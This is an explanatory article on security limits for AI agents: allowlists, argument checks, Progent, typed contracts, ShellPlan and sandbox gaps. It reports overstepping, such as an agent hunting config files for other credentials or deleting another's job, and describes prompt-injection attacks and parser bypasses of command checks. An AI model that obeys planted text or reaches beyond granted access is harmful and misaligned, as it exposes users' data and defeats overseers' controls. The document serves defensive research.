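# Allowlists, capability approval and process isolation as limits on AI agents

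## How an agent's request becomes an action

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on its output. A user describes a task in plain words. The model requests an operation, such as a database search or an email, receives the result as text, and then requests the next operation. The model produces only text. A separate program, the executor, parses that text and carries out the operation. In coding agents, the executor is part of the harness, the program that runs the model in a loop. An agent affects the world only through its executor, so engineers who want to limit the damage it can do put most of their restrictions in or around that program.

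One approach is to give the executor an allowlist of permitted actions and have it refuse everything else. Many systems add capability approval, in which a person or a policy decides whether the agent gets a particular permission, for one use or for longer. Another approach, process isolation, runs each permitted action in its own process, a running program whose memory other programs cannot normally read, so that a fault in one action does not expose the others' data. Both approaches are older than language models, and much of the reasoning behind them comes from 1970s operating-system research.

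### The path of one request

An operations agent at an invented company reads support tickets, queries the customer database, sends email and deploys software. Each of these is an action, meaning an operation that the executor can perform. Each action has a handler, which is the code inside the executor that performs it. Each action also has its own credential: a token that gives access to every support ticket, a password for a database account that can read every customer record, a key for sending mail from the company's address, and a deployment key for replacing the software on the production servers. In the simplest build, all four handlers run in one process, which holds all four credentials.

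A customer opens a ticket to ask when her contract ends, and an employee tells the agent to answer it. The model has already received a schema that gives each action's name, purpose and argument format, but it never receives the handler's code. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model's output contains the name of a tool and its arguments in JSON, a text format for structured data. Once it has the ticket and the contract's end date, the model produces a request to send an email, with a recipient, a subject and a body, but the email itself does not exist yet.

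The executor now parses the proposal and, if the developer has built a check, applies it. The check has to run before the handler starts but after the model has produced the arguments, because the name of the email action does not show who will receive the message. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), which deals with agents that disclose private material through well-formed tool calls, places its monitor at this point. The monitor rejects any unregistered tool, checks each part of the arguments, and forwards only the version it has checked. It takes facts about the task and the tool's destination from the application's own records. It does not rely on text from the model or a retrieved document for these facts, so a claim in the arguments that the customer has consented has no effect.

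If the request passes, the email handler builds the message, connects to the mail provider and presents the key. The provider verifies the key and sends the mail. It doesn't receive the ticket, the employee's instruction or the result of the executor's check. The key permits any email to anyone, even if the company meant to permit only one email to one customer.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's engineers changed where they keep an agent's credentials. They first put the credentials in a single container, a packaged environment that shares the machine's operating system, along with the harness, the session's records and the code that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote. An attacker who could steer the model only had to make it read its own environment to get the credentials. The engineers then moved the credentials for custom tools into a vault outside the container.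 A proxy now receives a token for the session, fetches the matching credential and calls the outside service itself, so the harness never holds the credential. The proxy is a broker, a trusted process that keeps a credential and performs narrow operations for processes that lack it.

The result then goes back to the model, and the loop continues until the model stops requesting actions. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) trace this loop in open-source agents such as OpenClaw and compare it to an operating system. In their comparison, the model is an untrusted user, the tools are system calls (the fixed requests through which programs obtain services from the kernel, the system's core), and the software around the model is the kernel. The comparison is inexact because a real kernel runs beneath its users' programs, with hardware helping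 to keep them out, while in many of the agents they describe, the model, its control code, the tools and the file access all operate in one trust domain.

Some actions run outside the developer's code. Anthropic's servers normally run web search and a few other tools, and pass the output to the model before the application receives a response. The developer chooses whether to enable such a tool, but any check on individual calls would have to be done by Anthropic.

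### Admission, confinement and separation

Admission is the decision whether an action may run. It happens at the executor's check, where the request is still in a readable form, such as "send this text to this address". However, the check can only evaluate a description of the action. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a security monitor at the edge of the agent's environment, points out that monitors at the tool-dispatch layer have access only to what the agent declares. If the declared action is "run the tests", the check can't detect that the tests delete a file.

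Confinement limits what running code can reach, whichever request started it. In a sandbox, for instance, the operating system or a virtual machine restricts access to files, the network and system calls. The monitor in *Kairos* sits where all input and output crosses the sandbox's boundary, so its coverage does not depend on which tool the agent used. But the meaning of the request is lost at that point. The monitor can only approximate where a piece of data came from, and nobody can specify in advance everything the user might intend. According to *Kairos*, a monitor that can only allow or refuse must either block legitimate work or let attacks through, so the proposed system can also hold an effect back and release it later.

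Separation determines which actions share authority, meaning everything a process can do with the accounts, credentials, files and network routes it holds, whether or not anyone intended it. In the plain build of the operations agent, the email handler has the authority to deploy software because the deployment key is in the same process, even though none of the handler's code deploys anything. If the company gives each handler its own process and credential, the agent can still perform the same four actions under the same allowlist, but the email handler can no longer deploy software.

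The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Its documentation (Model Context Protocol, 2026) states as a design principle that servers, the programs that offer the tools, should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. However, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, cite earlier research that found no mechanism for runtime isolation in the protocol itself, which leaves enforcement to whoever runs the servers.

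A capability is a deliberately granted permission to perform a stated kind of operation on a stated resource, such as "send email to the customer who opened this ticket". Authority is everything the process can in fact do, whether or not anyone deliberately granted it. The difference between the two largely determines the blast radius, the most damage one failure can cause. A failure that stays within the executor's checks can do no more than the granted capabilities allow, while a failure inside the process can use all of the process's authority.

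### The principles of 1975

The standard source for this way of thinking is *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial on shared computers. It presents eight design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and designers of agent security still cite them often.

Saltzer and Schroeder's best-known principle, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. For an ordinary application, the developer can work out that set in advance. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, show why this fails for an agent. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers manage code. The agent needs permission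 only to open that issue and write in the comment box, but nobody could have written that policy before the user made the request. When the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right policy changes, and the model's context already contains text from strangers. Erasing the context would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder caution about shortcuts that remember the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. A standing approval for an agent is one such shortcut. Agents also tend to have several ways to produce the same effect. A careful check on the email action achieves little if the agent can run a shell command that contacts the mail provider directly. Christodorescu and colleagues warn of such gaps where enforcement happens only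 at the tool call. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a design in which every cloud interface that can change something accepts only the broker's credentials, so a request that bypasses the broker fails at its destination.

The case for allowlists rests on fail-safe defaults, the principle that access should depend on permission rather than exclusion. A mistake in an allowlist usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a denylist lets something through, and in normal use nobody may notice. Under the principle of least common mechanism, designers minimise the machinery that several users share and depend on, since every shared piece is a possible path between them. Saltzer and Schroeder had human users in mind, but the same reasoning applies to handlers in one process. Economy of mechanism means keeping protection code small enough to inspect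 line by line, and open design means that protection does not rely on secrecy. Psychological acceptability means that people will routinely use the interface correctly, which is also a requirement for approval prompts.

The eighth principle, separation of privilege, is that one operation should need two keys, as a bank's safe-deposit box does, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to authorize it. An agent system follows this principle when a deployment needs both the model's request and an engineer's consent, and the agent cannot supply the consent itself. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorization rules for agents, makes that condition explicit by allowing the agent to propose calls but not to issue approvals or change the policy.

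Unlike separation of privilege, privilege separation means splitting a program into parts with different authority, so that the part exposed to attackers has little. The remote-login program OpenSSH is the usual example. The nearest idea in the 1975 paper is the protected subsystem, a set of procedures and data in its own domain that other programs can enter only at designated points. Pirch and colleagues object to the lack of privilege separation in all four agents they tested, which enforce file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. They add that moving functions out of an agent's core shifts complexity elsewhere but improves security only if the new parts have less privilege and the core mediates their interactions.

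People do confuse requiring two keys with dividing authority between processes. Hegelich and colleagues invoke the two-key principle against sessions in which one agent may read secrets, run shell commands and open network connections. Their complaint is sound, but it concerns too much authority in one place, which a second key would not fix. The operations agent could require two signatures for every deployment and still keep the deployment key in the same process as its email handler. It could also run the deployment handler in a separate process and let that process act on any single well-formed request.

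### Four causes of harm

How much a limit helps depends on what went wrong. The simplest cause is a model error. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on a log of such incidents with the company's coding agent. In one, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to somebody else. In another, the agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic separates honest mistakes from overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. It also lists a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. These cases look alike from the executor's side, because the bad request comes from the model and no outsider planted it. However, a misaligned model might search for gaps in a check that an erring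 model would find only by accident.

In prompt injection, an outsider places text in material that the agent will read, and the model follows it as an instruction. A ticket could contain a line telling the operations agent to email the customer list to a given address, even though the employee asked only for a polite reply. Willison, a programmer who writes a blog on language models, treats accidental damage and injection as separate safety problems and worries more about injection. An attacker can choose the most harmful request and rephrase it until it works.

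A user may also ask for something harmful. An employee who is about to leave could tell the operations agent to send the customer list to a private address, and the model would be following its instructions faithfully. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication of shared systems is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. Anthropic's list omits this case, which fits a product whose checks use the user's own words to decide what is permitted. Such checks offer little protection against a user who intends harm.

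In the remaining case, the model and the user both behave well, but the handler's code is compromised. Pirch and colleagues describe how a malicious skill, an add-on that extends an agent, can overwrite a helper script or register its own version of a trusted tool, so that a proper request runs the attacker's code. *Agenra* gives another example, in which a compromised address directory returns the wrong address and the monitor correctly applies its rule and lets the message go there. An admission check can work correctly and still not help here, because the harm starts after it. If an attacker has tampered with the mail library in the operations agent's single process, the library may send the reply about the contract date as the employee wanted while also reading the deployment key from memory.

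## Allowlists of tools and their arguments

The simplest allowlist for an executor contains only tool names, which is usually too coarse. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo, a test suite in which agents do office and banking tasks that include text planted to mislead them. A user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The right call changes scheduled payment 7 to 1,200. The notice also contains a planted instruction to redirect payment 6, the user's Spotify subscription, to the attacker's account. Both calls use the same tool, so a list of names must allow both or neither.

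### From request to refusal

A useful check therefore covers the arguments as well. The executor looks up the tool's name and rejects the call if the name isn't registered. It compares the arguments with the tool's schema to catch a missing field, an extra one, or text where a number belongs. It then tests the values, such as the recipient or the account number, against the allowlist. It also checks that the user is allowed to perform the operation and that the current task calls for it. It applies limits on rate or count last, so that a call that fails an earlier test doesn't use any of the quota. The handler runs only if the call passes all of these checks.

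Any of these tests can break. The database of user rights may time out, or a malformed address may crash the parser. The executor has to treat every such error as a refusal, because otherwise an attacker who can't satisfy a test can get past it by breaking it. This means a database outage stops the agent's work, but somebody will notice that quickly.

For the operations agent, a policy for the email tool might look like this:

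```
allow send_email(to, subject, body, attachments) when
    fields_match_schema(call)
    and user.may("write to customers")
    and to in contacts(current_ticket)
    and attachments == []
    and take_one(user, "email", limit = 5 per day)

if a condition fails or raises an error: refuse
if no rule admits the call: refuse
```

The rights and the ticket's contacts come from the company's records, which the model cannot edit. The last condition checks and lowers the allowance in a single step, so two simultaneous calls can't both be approved as the fifth message.

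Suppose the employee has sent two messages today and asks the agent to tell the customer when her contract ends. The model requests an email to the customer's address with a one-sentence body and no attachments. The fields match, the employee may write to customers, and the address belongs to the ticket. The allowance falls from three messages to two, and the handler sends the email.

Now suppose a planted line in the ticket leads the model to request an email to an unknown address, with the customer list in the body. The fields match again and the employee still may email customers, but the address isn't among the ticket's contacts. The executor rejects the request, leaves the allowance at two, and returns an error to the model.

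After a refusal, the model may try something else. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that tool failures substantially increased their use of tools more powerful than the job required. Refusals may well have the same effect, so the company has to apply the recipient rule to every tool that can send data out, including any shell.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a changed contact can invalidate a message already in the queue, and that retrying an operation whose outcome is unknown can repeat it. The executor should therefore check each message immediately before sending it. If the mail provider times out, the executor should count the message as sent, to avoid sending it twice.

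### Progent

A fixed policy suits an agent with one job, but a general assistant needs a different policy for almost every request, and nobody can write them all by hand. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the policy for each task and ordinary code enforces it.

Each rule in a Progent policy allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. The conditions can use comparisons, list membership, array lengths or text patterns. Progent applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, a blocked call produces an error message with the reason, but it can instead end the run or go to the user for a decision.

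In the paper's running example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes a second policy that adds tools for reading mail, looking up the account and posting. Once the agent has found the account name, a third policy restricts posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call and the agent goes on to post the summary.

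The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before it has read anything an attacker could have planted. After each tool call, it decides without access to the result whether the policy may need an update. If so, it uses the result to draft the update. Organisations, developers and users can also write permanent rules by hand, and the model's policy cannot allow anything those rules forbid.

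Because an attacker may have influenced the draft policy, Progent compares it with the policy in force. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P permits. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and Progent applies it at once. Any other change, including a swap of one permission for another, is an expansion and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, looks for a call that P′ permits and P does not. The set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. The solver will not flag a first policy from the model that is too broad, because it checks only whether later policies permit new calls.

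Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on ASB, another test suite for planted instructions, from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as without it. The August 2024 release of GPT-4o served as both the agent and the policy writer. The third version of the Progent paper dates from May 2026, according to the reference list of *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026).

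In those runs, Progent accepted every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore contributed nothing to the 1.0% attack success rate, which is evidence that GPT-4o writes good policies. When the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, though Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Only 6% of updates were expansions. Some newer models are also less vulnerable without Progent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

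*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that handwritten policies are error-prone and that updates depend on the model filtering malicious instructions out of tool results. The solver addresses the second problem only if Progent doesn't approve every expansion automatically. A person can review the expansions, or Progent can deny them all, which was the most secure of the settings that need no reviewer. But when Shi and colleagues planted text telling the policy writer to permit the attacker's tools, attacks succeeded only marginally more often, even with automatic approval.

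### Typed action contracts

*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) derives the allowlist from the user's existing rights in a business application. The application's developers write a typed contract for each action, which contains the action's input format, the permission it requires, a validation function and the code that carries it out through the application's normal services. For each user, the application evaluates the permission condition in every contract and shows the model only the actions that pass. If a condition raises an error, the action stays off the list. The application recomputes the list when the user's role or workspace changes and checks the permission again just before executing an action.

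In one trial, a user with a restricted role asked the model to create a client record. That user had access to only three of the six registered actions, and creating a client wasn't one of them, so the model replied that it lacked the capability.

A company already maintains its users' rights, and planted text cannot change them. But those rights are much broader than any one task. If an employee can delete clients, her agent can delete them too, even when its task is to correct a phone number. Progent's policies fit the task more closely, but they rely on a model to work out what the task needs. A company can require every call to be within both the user's rights and the task's policy.

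Sohail and Haider ran 25 scenarios in a deployed customer-management application with GPT-4o-mini. The full system, which included permission filtering, validation and user confirmation, completed 23 and made no unsafe changes. With those three safeguards switched off, it completed 17 and changed the wrong record twice, although the application's server still stopped every unauthorized request. At least part of the gain in completed tasks came from better error messages. When a request lacked an email address and a phone number, the full system named the missing fields and the model asked for them, whereas after a generic error it guessed until the third attempt. The evidence is thin, with one run per scenario on Sohail and Haider's own product. None of the scenarios involved planted instructions, so the results don't show how well the design resists an attacker.

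### What an allowlist bounds

An allowlist of structured actions limits an agent to the effects that some sequence of allowed calls can produce. This limit applies only to calls made through the checked interface, and it depends on each handler doing nothing beyond its contract. When Progent runs as a proxy between an agent and its external tools, for example, it cannot check tools built into the agent. A handler with a compromised mail library can no longer be relied on to do only what its contract says.

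Even when both conditions hold, the list may permit far more than the task needs, and a low attack rate does not rule this out. If the model ignores the planted text, it never requests the harmful call, and nobody learns whether the executor would have allowed it. *Ajar* measures this directly. For each of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, it generates calls that the task does not need and submits them to the defence at each stage of the task. It then computes

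leakage = (total weight of unneeded calls allowed) / (total weight of unneeded calls submitted).

A reversible read of the user's own data has weight 1, while an irreversible action that affects money or a third party has weight 27. A defence that refuses every call would get the best possible score, zero, so Sharma and colleagues also report the share of necessary calls that each defence allows.

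The researchers tested five defences, including Progent, and found that leakage varied widely. Two of the five differed by less than 0.009 in leakage but by 37 percentage points in the share of tasks their agents completed. Leakage also changed with the model that made the decisions, and when the researchers asked the same questions again.

### Harm from permitted actions

Even if every handler were perfect, the email policy above would still allow a message that gives the right customer the wrong date or promises her a refund, because none of its conditions covers the meaning of the body. The two wrong changes in Sohail and Haider's trials were of this kind. In one scenario, a user asked the model to change John's phone number in a workspace with three clients named John. Without the extra checks, the model changed the wrong John's number and reported success. The user had the right to edit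 all three records and the arguments were valid, so the server accepted the change. The full system is supposed to list the candidates and ask the user to choose, which it did in three of four ambiguous cases.

An attacker can exploit the same gap. Two of AgentDojo's attacks try to steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues left both out of their evaluation, arguing that even a person could not detect such manipulation. They also state that Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the privileges a task needs.

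Permitted actions can also do harm in combination. The operations agent may read customer records and email a ticket's contacts, including the customer who opened it. An attacker can therefore open a ticket and plant a request for someone else's record in it. If the agent follows the request, it reads the record and emails it to the attacker, and both actions are permitted. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) attributes such failures to checking each tool's policy in isolation, since a sequence of authorized calls can give an agent more access than any one policy was meant to grant. Reviewing the combinations by hand soon becomes impractical, because 39 tools make 1,482 ordered pairs, not counting longer sequences.

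Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, extends the problem to several agents. One agent may write to a folder that another reads, or may approve access to data that it cannot read itself. Parisel proposes a score for how far apart two actions lie in an organisation:

d(a, b) = F · 2^−(2D+1)

Here a and b act on different resources, D is the depth of the smallest organisational unit that contains both, and F rises from 1 to 2 with the sensitivity of the data. If that unit is the whole company, D is 0 and the score is at least 1/2. If it is a team two levels down, the score is at most 1/16. A reviewer links two agents if the largest score between their relevant actions reaches a chosen threshold and either the agents can communicate or one writes what the other reads. The score, which Parisel calls a compositional blast radius, measures organisational distance rather than damage.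 A link means only that one agent could influence the other, so the method helps a reviewer decide where to look. Parisel illustrates it on an invented company.

### Narrower lists, data-flow checks and their cost

A developer can shorten the allowlist for each step of a task. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends that the model write a complete plan before it reads any outside material, and that each step have access only to the tool it needs. For example, while the agent adds up a bill, it can use a calculator but cannot send email. The paper also recommends giving each agent a role that limits what any plan can request.

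This removes many combinations, but not those the task requires. In an example from Del Rosario and colleagues, the plan is to find a company report on the web and email a summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the web page can't add a step, but their text still reaches the chief executive in the email. The operations agent has the same problem, because answering a customer requires reading a record and then sending an email.

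The other reply is to check where data came from and where it is going. SEAgent, the system in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), keeps a graph of the agent's calls and matches rules against paths through it. One rule, meant to stop the theft of private data, covers any path that starts at a tool that supplied data and ends at the email tool. For the operations agent, a blanket rule against emailing after reading a customer record would block the theft, but also every legitimate answer about a contract. The company needs a narrower rule that lets data about a customer go only to that customer.

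To enforce such a rule, the executor has to label each piece of data and keep the label attached as the data moves. This is difficult because once the model has read two customers' records, the executor can't reliably tell which of them the next email draws on. A cautious system must therefore assume both and refuse to send the email to either customer. Zhou and Zhang's survey says these systems depend on accurate labels and reliable records of origin, among other things. Checks on the history of calls also work only for calls that the monitor observes. One system in the survey, Bounded Agents, uses a session's history to reject forbidden combinations, but its guarantee assumes that the executor admits calls one at a time.

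Both replies cause the executor to refuse legitimate work, and AgentDojo understates how much. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. The other 91 suit a policy derived from the user's request, which helps explain why Progent's first policy did so well there without updates. Li and colleagues built 60 tasks that all require replanning and contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that tells the agent to log in. These tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and offer 33 tools instead of 20.

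On these tasks Progent's agents completed far less work, because the policy writer struggled to assign accurate permissions across so many tools. CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a program and tracks the flow of data through it, did worse and completed none of the AgentDyn tasks in any setting, according to *DRIFT* (2025). *DRIFT* presents a competing defence and reports that this defence has the best balance. Three of its authors also worked on AgentDyn, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking. Sharma and colleagues, a separate group, found a similar problem on AgentDojo itself, where one of the five defences leaked little partly because it refused calls that its tasks were entitled to make.

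## Allowlists of shell commands and network destinations

Many agents also have a shell, a program that starts other programs in response to text commands. The operations agent's email tool has a separate field for the recipient, which the executor can compare with a list. A shell command, however, is a single string that may contain several programs, their options, the files they use and instructions for connecting them. Developers usually allowlist program names or text patterns for the shell, and domain names for the network. These entries are broader than they look, because a program has many functions and a domain leads to a service with many operations.

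### What a program's name covers

Suppose the company lets the operations agent look through server logs. It allows a few standard utilities that search, sort and display text, since these seem only to read. Some utilities of this kind can also write their output to a file named in an argument or start another program. Some also change their behavior according to environment variables, which are settings that a command can supply alongside the program's name. An allowlist entry that contains only the program's name permits all of these uses.

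An entry for a program designed to run other programs is broader still. Anthropic warns in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that a rule for such a program matches whatever command follows it. It also calls patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile". For example, a pattern meant to cover requests to one website misses the same request if the options come in a different order or the address is in a variable. If this happens with an allow rule, the user gets an extra prompt, but with a deny rule it can let the command through. Anthropic says that a deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Claude Code splits a compound command and requires permission for each part, and it asks the user when it can't parse a command. But a course at UT Austin teaches that rules of this kind govern tool calls, not the processes those calls start.

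A denylist of commands does worse, because its author has to think of every program that can produce the unwanted effect. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, collected 1,709 denylists for three coding agents from public projects. They used the commands each list blocked to infer which of seven file operations, such as reading, deleting and copying, it was meant to prevent. They then had a language model propose other commands with the same effect, and ran each one in a sandbox to see whether it worked. Depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that tried to block it missed at least one command. These figures are lower bounds, since the model may have missed some commands.

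To stop file reads completely, the lists would have had to block 217 more commands on average. Some gaps came from ignorance, as less popular commands were more likely to be missing. Others were probably deliberate, because people need multi-purpose programs for harmless work. Commands that could perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. Completing a list would therefore block many programs that the agent needs.

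### When the checker and the shell disagree

In most coding agents, the executor parses a command to decide whether to allow it, then passes the original string to the shell, which parses it again. *ParseGap*, a single-author preprint (Li, November 2026), tested the consequences in eight coding agents. Li gave each agent's unmodified checker a command, ran the same command in an isolated container, and recorded which programs started and which files changed.

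Sometimes the checker and the shell split the text differently, and the checker treated a second command as part of the first. In other cases they parsed the command the same way, but the permitted program could itself do something forbidden. Li assembled 55 cases in which a permitted inspection program had a forbidden effect, such as writing a file or starting another program. Each of the eight checkers allowed between 9 and 47 of them, and six allowed at least 39. A read-only sandbox from one of the products, tested alone on the same 55 cases, allowed no lasting file changes. That test counted only file changes, so it doesn't show whether the sandbox would have stopped a program from starting.

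The same product turned its sandbox off whenever a command matched the user's allow rules, so programs that a user had allowed because they seemed harmless ran without containment. Li argues that permission to run a command should never loosen the sandbox around it.

Li had two recent models operate the real products and obtained forbidden effects with every combination of model and product. Li asked the models directly for the test commands, so these trials show that an agent can reach the gaps, but not how often it would in ordinary work. The study also excluded reading secrets, so a permitted program that displayed a private key without changing anything would not have counted as a failure.

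### Parsing the command once

Li's remedy, ShellPlan, compiles the command into a structured plan, checks the plan and then carries out that same plan without using a shell. Suppose the operations agent issues a command to find and count the lines in a log that contain an error code. The plan contains two programs, the arguments of each, and a connection that carries the output of the first into the second. If the command uses a shell feature that ShellPlan doesn't support, ShellPlan starts no programs and refers the command to a person.

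ShellPlan then checks each program and its arguments against a specification of what is allowed. For about twenty common utilities, the specification lists the permitted options and limits how many file names the program may receive. If a utility would write to an extra file name, the specification does not allow one. ShellPlan refuses any option that the specification omits, even if nobody has found a way to abuse it.

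Some arguments aren't known until the command runs, because a variable or wildcard may expand into several file names. ShellPlan expands these itself and checks the resulting arguments again. It then has the operating system start each program with exactly those arguments. No shell receives the command text, so no shell can interpret it differently from ShellPlan.

ShellPlan's read-only policy lets a command discard its output but not redirect it into a file. If the policy permits writing in the project folder, ShellPlan checks the path before the command starts and again when it opens the file, in case somebody has replaced a folder with a link in the meantime. It also inspects a project's configuration before starting Git, the version-control program, because the configuration can make Git run other programs.

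Li proves that every program that ShellPlan starts directly is either part of the approved plan or one of a small, fixed set of checks. Li also proves limits on which files the approved programs can write and which other programs they can start, assuming that the utilities behave as specified and that the software outside the project folder is trustworthy. Li tested 1,213 options and found that ShellPlan parsed them all the same way as the installed utilities, after an earlier round of the same test had found nine mismatches.

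The specifications account for much of the protection. An earlier prototype without them allowed 32 of the 55 cases that used permitted inspection programs, while the full version allowed none. Across all of Li's static tests, ShellPlan allowed none of 4,174 attack commands. In a test with ten models, attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 runs without a gate and in none of the 90 with ShellPlan.

The agents also completed fewer harmless tasks with ShellPlan, 74 of 100 rather than 93. Nobody was available to review the commands that ShellPlan referred for approval, so each referral acted as a refusal, though the agent could try again. In 40 of the 100 runs, the prompt deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, and those runs account for 15 of the 19 lost tasks. The six frontier models completed 56 of their 60 tasks with ShellPlan and all 60 without it. The four smaller models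 fell from 33 of 40 tasks to 18, mostly because they were worse at finding another way to write a refused command.

A language model that judged each command let more of the harmless tasks finish, 87 in all, but also let 6 of the 90 attacks succeed. It took about six seconds per task, compared with roughly a millisecond for ShellPlan. This evidence suggests that a company with a capable model would lose only a modest amount of work by using ShellPlan, although Li designed both the gate and the tests. The preprint omits the code and some of the attack inputs while vendors repair their products, so outsiders can't yet repeat the work in full.

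Li's replay of commands from real coding sessions gave less favourable results. ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps in one collection but none of 108 in another, because every command there began by changing the working directory, which ShellPlan doesn't track. This limitation and the lack of a specification for one harmless utility caused most of the refusals across both collections, so further engineering could probably remove many of them.

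Some commands can't have a useful specification. A test runner executes whatever code the project contains, including code the agent has just written. When Li extended the read-only policy to permit a test runner, 44 of the 398 commands ShellPlan admitted had effects the policy would otherwise forbid, and all 44 were test runs. Such programs fall outside the second theorem. An allowlist entry for "run the tests" therefore permits anything the project's code can do with the process's permissions, and only a limit on the process itself can restrict those effects.

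ShellPlan is also a substantial piece of security software, with its own parser and file checks. Two rounds of review before the final version found 14 underlying security flaws. The last round found no successful attack in the cases ShellPlan's guarantees cover, but it found one unresolved case involving links inside a project's version-control data. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of economy of mechanism applies here, because a gate that reproduces much of a shell is hard to inspect line by line.

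*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) keeps shell syntax out of the policy decision. Its gate receives a typed action, such as "delete", with the files it affects and the identity of the program. A separate component translates command strings into this form and doesn't guess when it can't determine what a string would do. An agent can also send the typed action directly, which avoids parsing shell text. The gate follows links to find a file's real location, so a path that appears to be inside the project doesn't pass if it leads elsewhere.

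If the gate approves an action, it issues a single-use credential tied to the exact files, arguments and content, so a changed or repeated request fails. In a test of 65 commands, 25 had effects outside their permitted area without the gate and none did with it, and the gate blocked no harmless commands. The test was small and run by a single independent researcher. Jing also reports that the gate cannot carry state from one statement to the next or account for effects outside the file system, so it does not prevent data from leaving over the network.

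### Which program is reading

Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, describes using a coding agent on a program that simulates fluid flow. The main concern was what the agent could read, because some of the source files contain unpublished or licensed models, and anything the agent reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, also needs those files, so Roy wanted a rule that lets the compiler, but not the agent, read them.

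The available controls could not express this rule because none of them distinguishes a read by the compiler from a read by the agent. The agent's permission rules match the text of a command or a path, and its sandbox matches a path. The container limits which folders the agent can reach, but the build needs the protected files to be in one of those folders. The agent starts the compiler from its own shell, and both run under the same user account.

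Roy listed fifteen routes by which the contents of a protected file could reach the agent. The permission rules and the sandbox both covered two of them. The sandbox alone covered seven, mostly commands that reached the file without a name or path that the rules would match. The rules alone covered one, the agent's built-in tool for reading files, which runs outside the sandbox. Neither control covered the remaining five, in which either a program that the rules permitted, such as the compiler or the version-control system, returned the protected text, or a helper program read it outside the sandbox.

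Roy classified the routes without a second assessor. Of the 30 judgements about the rules and the sandbox, Roy inferred 21 from the vendor's documentation or from the way shells work. Roy tried only two of the fifteen routes, on decoy files, and the agent's controls refused both. Each route stands for a class of commands, so the counts don't measure how often an attack would succeed. The University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code, the agent Roy uses, gives some independent support for the division between the two controls. It says the sandbox governs shell commands and the processes they start, but not the built-in tool for reading files.

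Roy also kept a denylist for the same two protected locations and revised it four times over five weeks, expanding it from 14 rules to 488, 540, 556 and finally 586. The list still had a gap after the number of new command names per revision had fallen from 118 to 13 to 4. The fourth revision added 30 rules and no new names, because fifteen commands already on the list had mistakenly been blocked for a protected folder but not for a single protected file. The rule language could not express that two locations need the same protection, so Roy now generates the rules from one inventory of protected files.

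Matching on command text also disrupted ordinary work. Over seven weeks, the agent's transcripts recorded 64 refused commands, most of them under rules unrelated to the protected files. Roy attributed 28 refusals to rules that confine the agent, for example to one directory on a remote machine, and 26 to a rule against destructive commands. At least four concerned a protected file, but the sorting method may have missed others. In 54 cases, the agent had chained several commands and only one part broke a rule, but the harness refused the whole chain.

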